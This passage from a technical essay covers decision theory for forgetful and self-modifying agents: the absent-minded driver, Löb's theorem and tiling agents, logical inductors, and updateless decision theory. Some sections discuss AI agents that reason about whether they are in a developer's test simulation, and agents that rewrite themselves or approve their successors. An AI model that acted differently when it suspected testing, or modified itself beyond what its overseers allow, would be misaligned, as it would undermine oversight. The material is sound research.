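(1 − p) + 3p² = 1 − p + 3p².

The driver does best by always driving on, which brings 3. But suppose he always leaves. He then knows that any junction he reaches is the first, where leaving brings 1. If he drove on, he would reach the second junction, mistake it for the first, and leave there for 0. He is therefore right to leave, even though he has the same goal at both junctions.

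The table shows what the driver would think at a junction under different rules, if he judges which junction he is at by how often he would reach each one.

| Probability of driving on under the rule | Chance that this is the first junction | Value of leaving now | Value of driving on now | Value of the trip, seen from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
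| 1/6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

A driver who expects to drive on more than 1/6 of the time prefers to drive on, and one who expects to do so less often prefers to leave. "Always leave" and "always drive on" are therefore both stable, and "always leave" is a self-distrusting equilibrium.

Cautious experiments may strengthen the distrust. If the driver drives on one time in ten at each junction, the average value of his trips falls from 1 to 0.93, because after passing the first junction he usually leaves at the second. He does better than before only if he drives on more than a third of the time. The agent that feared its successors' punishment could deviate once and see whether the next instance punished it. This driver's fear is correct as long as he rarely drives on, and he can disprove it only by driving on more often at both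 junctions.

A plan made in the bar would help the driver if he could remember it, because he could follow his decision to drive on at both junctions without knowing which one he had reached. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and colleagues make a similar point about the original driver, who can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage. If the driver in this version forgets the plan as well, he has to guess which rule he is following, and either guess can be right.

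### Where the driver thinks he is

These results depend on how the driver assigns probabilities to being at each junction. The table uses *frequency beliefs*, which set the probability of being at a junction equal to its share of all junction visits over many trips. The probability of being at the first junction is then 1/(1 + p).

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a method that divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the junctions the driver reaches on it. The first junction gets the whole probability of a trip that ends at the first exit and half the probability of a longer trip, for a total of 1 − p/2.

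Under this second method, the best rule for the original driver is no longer stable. A driver who follows the 2/3 rule thinks he is at the first junction with probability 2/3, so driving on is worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3. The choice of method matters less for the distrustful driver. Both of his fixed rules remain stable, and the tipping point moves from 1/6 to about 0.21. If he always leaves, he is certain that he is at the first junction under either method, so leaving remains his best choice under both.

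One argument for frequency beliefs is that the trip-based method can make the driver accept bad bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether he meets one junction or two. At every junction someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the short trip and costs him $1 if he is on the long one. Under the trip-based method he gives each trip a probability of one half, so he accepts every time. But he wins $1.10 on a short trip and loses $2 on a long one, an average loss of 45 cents per trip. With frequency beliefs he would give the short trip a probability of one third and refuse.

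Frequency beliefs have an odd consequence of their own, which Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Grove and Halpern in their survey. In the bar, the original driver values his trip at 4/3. When he reaches a junction, he values it at 1.6, even though he knew all along that he would reach one. He would then refuse 4/3 to give up the trip, an offer that would have seemed fair in the bar.

### Why the best rule is always stable

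The distrustful driver's best rule is also stable. In the two-step task, this is because both instances share the same payoff. If one instance could gain by departing from the best plan, its departure would raise the payoff for both, so the plan would not have been the best.

The driver needs a slightly longer argument, because he cannot plan to act differently at two junctions that look the same to him. Suppose he raises p by a tiny amount. The effect on the value of the whole trip is the sum of the effects at the two junctions, each weighted by how often he reaches it. Frequency beliefs weight the junctions in the same proportion. For the distrustful driver,

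slope of the trip's value = 6p − 1 = (1 + p) × (value of driving on − value of leaving).

If driving on looks better to the driver at a junction, then a slightly higher probability p of driving on also looks better when he plans at the bar. No small change to the best rule can improve it, so no instance expects to gain by changing its action. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best rule is a multiselves equilibrium in every finite decision problem with imperfect recall.

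An agent with a shared goal always has a good equilibrium available, but it may be in a worse one. The multiselves test depends only on the slope of the payoff, which can be zero even at a bad rule. In the table, leaving and driving on are worth the same when p is 1/6, so that rule is also a multiselves equilibrium, even though it is the worst rule the driver could follow. A small change to p in either direction would improve his trip, but by too little for a test that considers one junction at a time to detect.

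Stricter notions of equilibrium do not solve the problem. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extended the multiselves approach to games with several players and defined four increasingly strict versions. The weakest, the multiselves agent equilibrium, covers only the situations that the strategies actually lead to. The strictest, the multiselves perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to remain stable, or nearly so, when players occasionally choose each available action by mistake. The rule with p at 1/6 meets even this standard, and so does "always leave", because a driver who drives on by mistake one time in a hundred is still far below the tipping point.

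Lambert and colleagues mainly asked whether equilibria exist at all. In their example, a driver on the same kind of highway is fleeing a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway, and a camera guards the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 otherwise. Whatever he does, randomising at each junction is worse for her than the better of her two fixed rules, always leaving or always driving on, because she may pass the first exit and then leave at the second. But if she uses a fixed rule, he can wait where she will go, and she would then want to switch. The game therefore has no ordinary Nash equilibrium in rules of this kind, but it does have a multiselves equilibrium, in which she drives on with a probability of about 62 percent and he waits at the first exit with a probability of about 45 percent.

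Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of each of their four kinds. The proof replaces a forgetful player with several agents who share the player's payoff, such as two for the driver. Chance determines which agent acts at which junction, and the agents do not learn the assignment. Each agent acts only once and so has nothing to forget, and standard methods show that the new game has an equilibrium in which the agents follow the same rule. That equilibrium translates back into one for the original player. The proof relies on frequency beliefs, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for other kinds of beliefs.

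The requirement that the agents follow the same rule matters. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Itzhak Gilboa's similar two-agent version of the original driver's problem has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. This equilibrium is worth 2 on average, but the driver cannot use it because he does not know which agent he is.

### If one choice counts for both junctions

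The multiselves approach assumes that a driver who changes his action at one junction would not change it at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead him to believe this, since he will face identical circumstances there. Aumann and colleagues think it would take wizardry for him to control an action at a junction where he isn't. Whether the distrustful driver can get stuck depends on which side is right.

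Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium for each position and name the two after theories of rational choice. In a *causal* equilibrium, an instance considers changing only its present action, as in the multiselves approach. In an *evidential* equilibrium, it treats its present choice as evidence that it makes the same choice every time it faces the same situation. The LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that poor memory alone links the driver's two choices, with no outside predictor of his behaviour.

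Under the evidential view, "always leave" is not an equilibrium. A driver who considers driving on assumes he would do so at both junctions, so he compares a payoff of 3 for driving on with 1 for leaving. Tewolde and colleagues show that when an agent faces only one kind of situation, its evidential equilibria are exactly its best rules.

The evidential view does not help in the two-step task, because the steps are different situations and an instance's choice at one is no evidence about the choice at the other. Tewolde and colleagues show that the two views give the same equilibria whenever an agent never faces the same situation twice in one run, so "neither works" remains an equilibrium on both. If the agent were more forgetful and could not tell which step it was at, this equilibrium would disappear under the evidential view, because a decision to work would then count for both steps.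 An agent that chose one rule for all its instances in advance would avoid it without this extra forgetfulness.

### Finding a stable rule and finding the best one

An agent in a bad equilibrium might try to calculate its best rule. The driver can do this by hand, but in larger problems the calculation may be infeasible. Tewolde and colleagues report that deciding whether an agent with imperfect recall can achieve a given payoff, even approximately, is *NP-complete*. No known method solves all such problems in a time that grows only moderately with their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard even without chance and when the agent faces a single kind of situation at most twice. The driver's problem has that form, and it is easy only because he has just two actions.

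Finding some causal equilibrium is easier. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) showed that for one player this is about as hard as following a slope until it levels off, and Tewolde and colleagues add that a moderately precise answer can be found in a manageable amount of time. Evidential equilibria are harder to find, but a moderately precise answer is still manageable if each situation has few actions.

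Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The distrustful driver shows what such an agent might give up. If he keeps adjusting p in whichever direction looks better to him at a junction, he ends up always driving on if he starts above 1/6 and always leaving if he starts below it. The procedure is quick and always reaches a stable rule, but he can't learn from it that another stable rule is worth three times as much.

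Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game with several players and imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, or an evidential one, is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. Causal equilibria always exist in these games, and finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game without forgetting.

### Erased memories and simulated situations

People rarely forget as neatly as the driver does. Tewolde and colleagues think imperfect recall matters more for artificial agents than for people, because designers often have reasons to build it in. The first programs to beat the best human players at no-limit Texas hold'em discarded unimportant details of the past so that they could represent the present in more detail. Designers may also protect private data by making an agent forget. An agent that runs on several machines may have to act on one before it learns what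 happened on another, which has the same effect as forgetting.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, add that someone can erase an AI agent's memory, run several copies of the agent, or place it in a simulation it cannot tell from reality. Suppose developers test a program once in such a simulation and then release it, and each time it can accept or decline a difficult task. If it declines in the test, they give it simpler work, worth 1. If it accepts in the test, the result is worth 3 if it accepts again after release and 0 if it declines. Like the distrustful driver, the program may decline every time because it expects to decline after its release.

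Kovarik and colleagues study whether simulation can create trust between two agents with different goals. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets, say, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Before they choose, a device simulates their encounter and shows them the result. One simulation is not enough, because agents who have just watched it know they are in the real encounter and so defect.

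The device works better if the simulated agents can use it too. Each use has a 99 percent chance of starting another simulation inside the current one. Otherwise, no simulation starts and the agents must act at once. The results then pass upwards, level by level, until the real agents act. All agents care only about the real outcome, but no agent knows whether it is itself real.

Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. An agent that has seen only cooperation gives itself a 1 percent chance of being real. If it is real, defecting gains it 2. If it isn't, the agents above will see the defection and defect, which lowers its real payoff from 3 to 1. The expected gain from defecting is 0.02 and the expected loss is 1.98, so the agent cooperates.

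Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which the discount factor is the probability of a further simulation. It therefore has the same wide range of equilibria, including permanent defection and some in which one agent extorts unfair terms from its opponent. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only if everyone gains from it, because each side would have to agree to let a program act on its behalf.

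The agents in this arrangement remember more than the driver does. Each can see how many simulations ran below it and what happened in them, so it never faces exactly the same situation twice in one run. Frequency beliefs and the trip-based method therefore give the same probabilities. If a single agent used the device alone, the proof for shared goals would apply, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium could keep it in distrust. The bad equilibria come from the conflict between the two agents.

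Whether an agent can recognise a simulation depends on the task. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors who each send a program to a trusted third party. She runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only a list of earlier results, so they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs had to donate through their owners' online bank accounts, she would also have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

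## A reasoner that must trust its successor's reasoning

The absent-minded driver would do better if he knew more about his other instances. But an agent can remember everything, share its successor's goals and know its successor's entire program, and still be unable to approve of that successor. The difficulty arises when the successor will reach conclusions that the present instance has not reached yet. The present instance cannot check each of those conclusions, so it has to trust the reasoning that will produce them.

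The earlier proof about shared goals left out this difficulty because it assumes an equilibrium, where instances already predict one another correctly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the obstacles facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent has to reason about itself as a physical object, and its future self is another thing whose behaviour it must predict. An agent design *tiles* if agents with that design willingly hand over to successors of the same design, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

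### Acting only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. Each alternative must come with a proof that its expected payoff is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, takes the alternative if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default action. The proofs use a *formal system* (a set of axioms and rules of inference), such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

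Anyone who trusts the formal system can trust this agent to do at least as well as its default. Now suppose the suggestion is to hand over to a successor that works the same way. By inspecting the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will depart from its own default only when it has a valid proof. To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true. In this model, leaving the program unchanged counts as choosing a successor, so the agent must prove the same thing even to approve staying as it is.

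If both instances use the same system, Löb's theorem blocks that step. The theorem applies to any system that can express basic arithmetic. If such a system proves "if this system proves S, then S is true", then it also proves S. It can therefore prove that its own proofs of a claim are reliable only if it can prove the claim anyway. If it could do this for every claim, including 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1.

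The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if the system proves L, then S is true".

1. Suppose the system proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system also proves that L is provable. From these two results it derives S. The system can follow this whole argument itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
2. By assumption, it proves "if S is provable, then S is true". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then S is true".
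3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so the system proves L.
4. By the first step, it then proves S.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named the consequence for self-modifying agents the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent cannot avoid the obstacle by adding the missing guarantee as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it could then prove that every action open to its successor is at least as good as the successor's default, which would give it a proof in favour of any action.

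The agent can still vouch for a weaker system. Let T0 be ZFC, and let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same guarantee for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 contains the guarantee for T6. That successor can then approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, which contains no such guarantee, so the argument cannot justify an eighth. Starting from T1000 would allow only a thousand rewrites, and each successor could still prove less than the one before.

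Under its rule, the T0 agent refuses because it lacks a proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. None of these instances expects its successor to do anything wrong. The pedestrian on the kerb could overcome his distrust by asking what his successor would want, but that question does not help this agent, because it already knows what its successor wants.

The problem extends beyond agents that write formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from self-referential sentences and three common assumptions about knowledge or belief: the agent draws the conclusions that follow from what it knows, knows what it knows, and knows every theorem of the logic. The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can form self-referential sentences, and that most models of agency in game theory are based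 on one of these logics. It proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency. A theory of common knowledge of rationality among an agent's instances would also have to avoid it if those instances can reason about their own reasoning.

### A button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning too much also fails. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a sound argument that a later instance will press it. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can do nothing now. Every instance reasons this way, so none of them ever presses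 the button.

Unlike the player in Ray's game, any instance here could reach the goal alone by pressing the button once, so "never press" is not a Nash equilibrium. It lasts because each instance falsely believes that a later one will press. No amount of waiting refutes that belief, since a later instance could still press the button after a million steps without a press. With a deadline, the reasoning would fail because the last instance would have no successor to rely on.

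*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* locates the flaw in a sequence of logical systems, one per instance, each of which treats the next as sound. Each instance leaves the button for a later one to press, so it is never pressed. Unlike the naive worker, the agent gains nothing from delay and postpones the press only because it trusts its successors.

An agent that uses ZFC alone escapes the paradox. Suppose it presses the button by default and does nothing only if it can prove that doing nothing is just as good. The Löbian obstacle stops it from proving this by trusting its successor, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back. They also report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to get around the obstacle, has the paradox in almost the same form.

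### Trust for some claims only

One promising approach limits the claims on which an instance trusts its successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound systems, so the agent never runs out of successors. Each system can prove that the next one's proofs are right, but only for claims that something holds at every time, where a finite calculation can check each time separately. "The AI does not destroy the world by time t, for any t" is such a claim if the environment is computable. "Somebody will press the button eventually" is not, because no finite calculation could refute it. Since every system in the sequence is sound, none can prove that somebody will press the button if nobody ever does.

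Discounting extends this guarantee to ordinary payoffs. To show that one plan is worth at least as much as another, the agent can take the first plan's rewards up to one date, add the most that plan could still bring afterwards, and compare the sum with the second plan's rewards up to another date. If the sum is at least as large for every pair of dates, so is the first plan's total. With δ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything after the first fifty steps adds at most about 0.05. The proof of the one-shot deviation principle also relied on distant rewards adding so little.

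*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor think but not act, which makes the question of trust easier. In practice, this could mean limiting which parts of its own program a machine may rewrite. For successors that act, the paper offers another solution, based on a nonstandard logic of what a reasoner may assert. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring programs that can modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification, and suggests that recent progress in verification and language models may make this possible. Such a proof can avoid the Löbian obstacle if it shows only that one change preserves one property, but not if that property covers everything later versions will approve based on their own proofs.

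Löb's theorem can also create trust. In the two-step task with a hidden first effort, suppose each instance follows the rule "work if there is a proof that the other works". Let S be the claim that both work. If S is provable, each instance finds a proof that the other works, so both work and S is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two rules alone, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S. Both instances then find the proof and work, although neither can see what the other did. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the theorem to reasoners with limited memory and computing time, so such arguments do not require an endless search for proofs.

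### Agents that predict instead of proving

An agent that acts on probabilities does not need certainty about its successor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) finds that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless to such an agent, provided that it foresees the consequences of a rewrite and judges the future by its present goals. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount in *Understanding Trust*.

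Ordinary probability theory is of limited use here because it assumes a reasoner that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so could work out what its successor will do. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the *logical inductor* for reasoners that need time to think. It sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical claims and revises them every day as it computes more. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true, so the price serves as a probability. By definition, no efficient trading strategy that risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits from these prices.

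Suppose the process kept a price of 0.3 on each of an endless series of claims that some distant digit of pi is a 7. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sold one share a day would gain 0.2 a day on average. A logical inductor does not allow unlimited gains like this, so its prices for such claims must approach 0.1 well before it computes the digits. Someone with a faster computer could still win a bet about a particular digit, because the process only has to avoid endless losses to strategies that are easy to find and carry out.

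The claims can also be about the inductor's own later prices, or about the actions of a program that consults those prices. An agent can therefore use an inductor to predict itself, and there is a restricted tiling theorem for such an agent. At every step the agent picks one of two actions, and its payoff is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of actions. The function is continuous, so a long enough initial stretch of actions fixes the payoff to within any chosen margin. The traders can see the past actions.

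According to the theorem, the agent's expected gain from letting any efficient program choose its next k actions, for a fixed k, eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative. The gain is measured relative to what is still at stake, since otherwise every late choice would look unimportant. The main condition is that the agent learns to value "whatever action I choose" the same as the particular action it does choose. It must do so even after histories in which something else picked a few of its actions, and the two values must converge at a predictable rate.

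The proof extends trust one step at a time. The agent takes the action it rates more highly, so by its own estimate no program can do better over one step. It also expects tomorrow's estimates to match today's on average, and knows that tomorrow's instance will take the action those estimates favour. So no program can do better over two steps either, and the same argument applies to each further step up to k.

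### Why the result is hard to extend

This agent trusts itself only in comparison with programs whose choices it can work out in advance. It reaches no conclusion about a successor that reasons better than it does, the case that made trust difficult. A more general proof would have to let the agent approve of a way of choosing without first translating it into a list of actions.

The payoff function is also restrictive because it depends only on the agent's actions, so it poorly represents a world in which others predict the agent and respond to the prediction. The agent could instead estimate its expected payoff given that it takes a certain series of actions, but any long series is very improbable, and estimates conditional on improbable events are unstable. The traders must also pick out claims about this particular agent from all the claims of mathematics, and they use the record of its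 past actions to do so.

Some remaining difficulties have appeared before in other forms. An agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, which usually include rewriting its own program. If later instances forget what the present one knows, it can no longer safely rely on the opinions it expects them to hold. An environment can also penalize whatever the agent's program predictably does, which gives the agent a reason to become a different program.

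Small doubts can also add up. Imagine a swimmer who can reach a distant island if she keeps swimming, but who thinks each of her later instances has a 1 percent chance of stopping and drowning. Reaching the island is worth 10, staying on the beach 1, and drowning −10. She should set out if the island is at most 59 steps away and stay on the beach if it is farther. If the island keeps receding, her estimates will eventually justify staying, even if every later instance would have kept swimming. The inductor's trust in itself becomes exact only in the limit, so at any finite time its remaining doubts can make a long enough plan seem not worth starting.

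*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* returns to these obstacles with an agent that looks only one step ahead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will act next. The post argues that if the first program maximises expected payoff, all its successors will too, given four assumptions. One is again that "whatever action I choose" is worth as much as the action actually chosen. Another is that the environment is fair, so learning that the agent chose an action does not by itself lower the payoff expected from it.

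The third assumption is that the agent can compute what a rival program would do next. Suppose the environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers, and another program has the full sequence. If the agent can compute the program's next step, it may copy that step and keep its own way of choosing, but if it can't, it has a reason to hand control to the program.

The fourth assumption caused the most trouble. It requires the agent's present estimate, given some fact, to equal the estimate it expects its successor to make given the same fact. A commenter called this unreasonable because a logical inductor may never become certain of a true claim that nobody can prove or disprove. The author replied that the proof needs the assumption only for facts the agent will have settled by the next step, but later reported being less confident in the assumption for conditions in general.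 The proof also fails if the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, but without exploration its estimates for unusual actions become unreliable. The author was also unsure how the agent would handle a version of the button problem in which it should delay pressing as long as possible but still press eventually.

### When inductors play one another

Logical inductors that play a game against one another can learn to anticipate each other's moves. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over the players' joint choices such that, if someone drew a combination from it and told each player only its own part, no player could gain by doing something else. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop, so driving on is best.

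*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* studies inductors that play the same game every day. It shows that, under certain conditions, any mix of outcomes to which their long-run record keeps returning is a correlated equilibrium of the one-day game. The proof adapts a 1997 result about *calibrated* players, whose forecasts match the actual frequencies. Each day, such a player makes its best reply to that day's forecast. Over all the days it makes a given move, its opponents' actual behaviour is an average of its forecasts for those days. A move that is best against each of those forecasts is also best against their average, and so against what the opponents actually did.

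The main condition is that a player's forecast of the others' moves does not change when it learns its own move. This condition fails if one inductor is powerful enough to predict another. In a guessing game described in the post, the weaker inductor makes the same move nearly every time, and the outcome need not be a correlated equilibrium.

The post's other example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If some wealthy traders make swerving look unattractive to one inductor on even days and to the other on odd days, each inductor learns to swerve on the days when its opponent goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because any attempt to break it ends in a crash. The post describes it as plausible that such superstitions arise generally, but gives no proof.

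Even full convergence would not be enough to remove distrust between the instances of a single agent. Suppose the hidden two-step task comes up every day, and a morning and an evening instance each use an inductor to forecast the other. "Both work" is a correlated equilibrium, but so are "neither works" and "both work only on even days", because on any given day each instance would lose by changing its action alone. The agent could settle into wasting every second day, with accurate forecasts supporting the habit.

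It is also doubtful whether the theorem applies to instances. They usually run the same program, so one instance's choice is evidence about the others' choices, which the theorem's main condition excludes. A commenter asks whether the condition can be shown to hold in any interesting case, such as perfectly symmetric players. Later instances may also have done more computing than earlier ones, in which case they are not equally strong. And the theorem is about players who meet repeatedly, while each instance acts once. It could describe an agent that repeats the same short task daily, but not one working on a single long project.

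### What tiles in *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues define one instance of an agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible observations at once.

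UDT 1.1 tiles easily if the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without one and earns the same payoff. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one large calculation fixes everything and no instance has to trust another. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*, that an instance must be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict in detail.

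UDT 1.0 allows that kind of trust, but an agent using it can get stuck distrusting itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a game like the forgetful choice between left and right, except that the agent chooses between a red and a green button and knows which try it is on. The agent gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it gives its other instance more than a two-thirds chance of choosing red, it chooses red. Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such traps don't occur, so, as they acknowledge, it shows little about how an agent comes to trust itself.

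Their main theorem states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, provided that five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification fixes the response to one other observation and causes no further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and then giving the new response anyway |
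| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values its later choice, known only as part of the best pair of actions, at least as highly as the best pair it could name |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses by the rule of UDT 1.0 |

Suppose a robot could solder its circuits tonight so that it takes a certain route tomorrow. Fairness means that soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and taking that route anyway. Pretending and taking the route is worth no more than the best pair of actions for tonight and tomorrow. By the third assumption, that pair is worth no more than tonight's best action followed by the pair's action for tomorrow. Coordination ensures that tomorrow's action will also look best by itself, and the robot knows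 it will choose the action that looks best. It can therefore do at least as well tonight without soldering.

The coordination assumption excludes cases like the button example. If the agent expects to choose red on the other try, red looks best on this one, even though choosing green both times is best overall. An instance that could force its successor to choose green would expect $10 instead of at most $5, so it would want the modification. The theorem therefore applies only to an agent that is not in this kind of self-distrusting equilibrium.

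Faith in Joint Argmax is also a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent that overestimates the move would also satisfy the assumption, so the theorem applies to complacency as well as well-founded trust. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will stay as it is, because the agent may have no strict preference for doing so.

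The paper presents its results as preliminary sketches. Demski and colleagues want to replace the idealised beliefs with those of a logical inductor, but an inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for commitments. At any finite time, an inductor also prices too few claims to cover every belief state the agent might later be in. A proposal by Sam Eisenstat addresses the second problem, but the rest of the programme is still conjecture.

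### A follow-up that allows for errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken these assumptions. It first allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by ε. The error doesn't grow in the proof, so the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most ε. The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decisions over many rounds and learns from its rewards. Under further conditions, the agent's average preference for modifying itself falls to zero.

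An average incentive to self-modify that shrinks toward zero is a weak form of safety when one rewrite can be permanent. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time by 1 unit. The average over the first 1,024 rounds would be about 0.01 and would keep falling, but the temptation would always return. If the agent acted on it even once, later learning might not undo the change.

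In one version, the manuscript also assumes that one action is best whatever the agent does at the other observation, and that the choice at one observation carries no information about the other. The first condition excludes the two buttons, where the best choice depends on the other try. Another version drops both conditions but commits the agent to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Such an agent would eventually try green twice and learn that this pays $10. The agent also picks both actions from a single table of estimates for pairs of actions, which removes much of the coordination problem that UDT 1.0 faces.

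The manuscript's claim to have completely solved the problem of omniscience for one class of environments is therefore too strong. The manuscript lists no author, date or review, and it builds on a theorem that Demski and colleagues themselves call a sketch, so its proofs need independent checking. It also leaves open what happens if the successor runs its own logical inductor, in which case the predecessor would have to trust prices it did not set.

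## Choosing one rule for all instances

The agent with the red and green buttons presses red because it expects to press red on the other try. It would escape this equilibrium if it compared whole rules instead of single presses. In a *policy-level choice*, the agent selects one rule for all its instances at once, and each instance follows it. Decision theorists and philosophers of willpower have developed versions of this idea, and *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* conjectures that a sense of identity can have the same effect with less calculation.

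### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory grew out of problems in which someone predicts what the agent will do. *UDT1.01*, the opening post of an online series on the theory, describes a standard one called counterfactual mugging. A nearly perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $100, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

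If the coin lands tails, paying loses the agent $10 and gains it nothing. But before the toss, a rule of paying had an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45 and a rule of refusing had an expected value of $0, so an updateless agent pays. It uses the result of the toss only to find out which part of its rule applies, and still judges the rule by all the outcomes that were possible before the toss.

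UDT 1.0 applies this standard to one response at a time. Wei Dai, who devised the theory, at first assumed that these separate choices would together produce the best overall rule, because instances that run the same program reason alike. He then found an apparent counterexample and proposed UDT 1.1 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

The difficulty arises when two identical agents receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and succeed only if one answers A and the other B. Each agent needs to answer differently from the other, but it can't tell what the other will answer. Under UDT 1.1, each agent first compares the four possible rules for assigning answers to inputs. Two of these rules succeed, and because the agents run the same program, they break the tie in the same way. Each then gives the answer that the chosen rule assigns to its input.

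McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure as a formula. Let f be a rule that assigns an output to every input, E a possible course of events, M(f, E) the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) the payoff. The agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E), summed over every E,

for each rule and finds the best one, f*. Only then does it take its actual input X into account, and its output is f*(X).

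In the hidden two-step task, UDT 1.0 can leave both instances idle. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares all four rules and works at both steps.

Comparing every rule soon becomes impossible as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent acts five times, choosing between two actions each time, and makes one of two observations between consecutive actions. Its rule must cover 31 situations, so there are about two billion possible rules. If it acts ten times, the number of rules has 308 digits. *UDT1.01* explains that no shortcut works in general, because an environment could reward one exact rule and penalise all others. The agent also has to choose at the start, when it knows least and has had the least time to think.

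### Two agents with a shared goal

The distrustful driver has few enough rules that he can compare them. He drives on even under UDT 1.0, because the same response applies at both junctions. He doesn't need to remember what he decided in the bar, since he can repeat the calculation at either junction and get the same answer.

The agent that fears endless punishment needs UDT 1.1. Its instances have different histories, so UDT 1.0 considers them separately. An instance that expects its successors to punish it still does best by conforming. The punishing instances have no reason to change either, because their response doesn't affect the payoff expected at the start as long as no instance deviates. Under UDT 1.1, the agent plays 2 at every step, for a total of 20.

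The agent could still choose a rule that contains a threat. "Play 2, but play 0 for ever if anyone fails to" is also worth 20 if nobody ever fails, so the agent has no reason to prefer the forgiving rule. But if each instance has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake and getting 0 for that step, the forgiving rule is worth 19.8 and the punishing one about 18.2. An agent that allows for its own mistakes therefore drops its threats.

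### The worker who would rather start tomorrow

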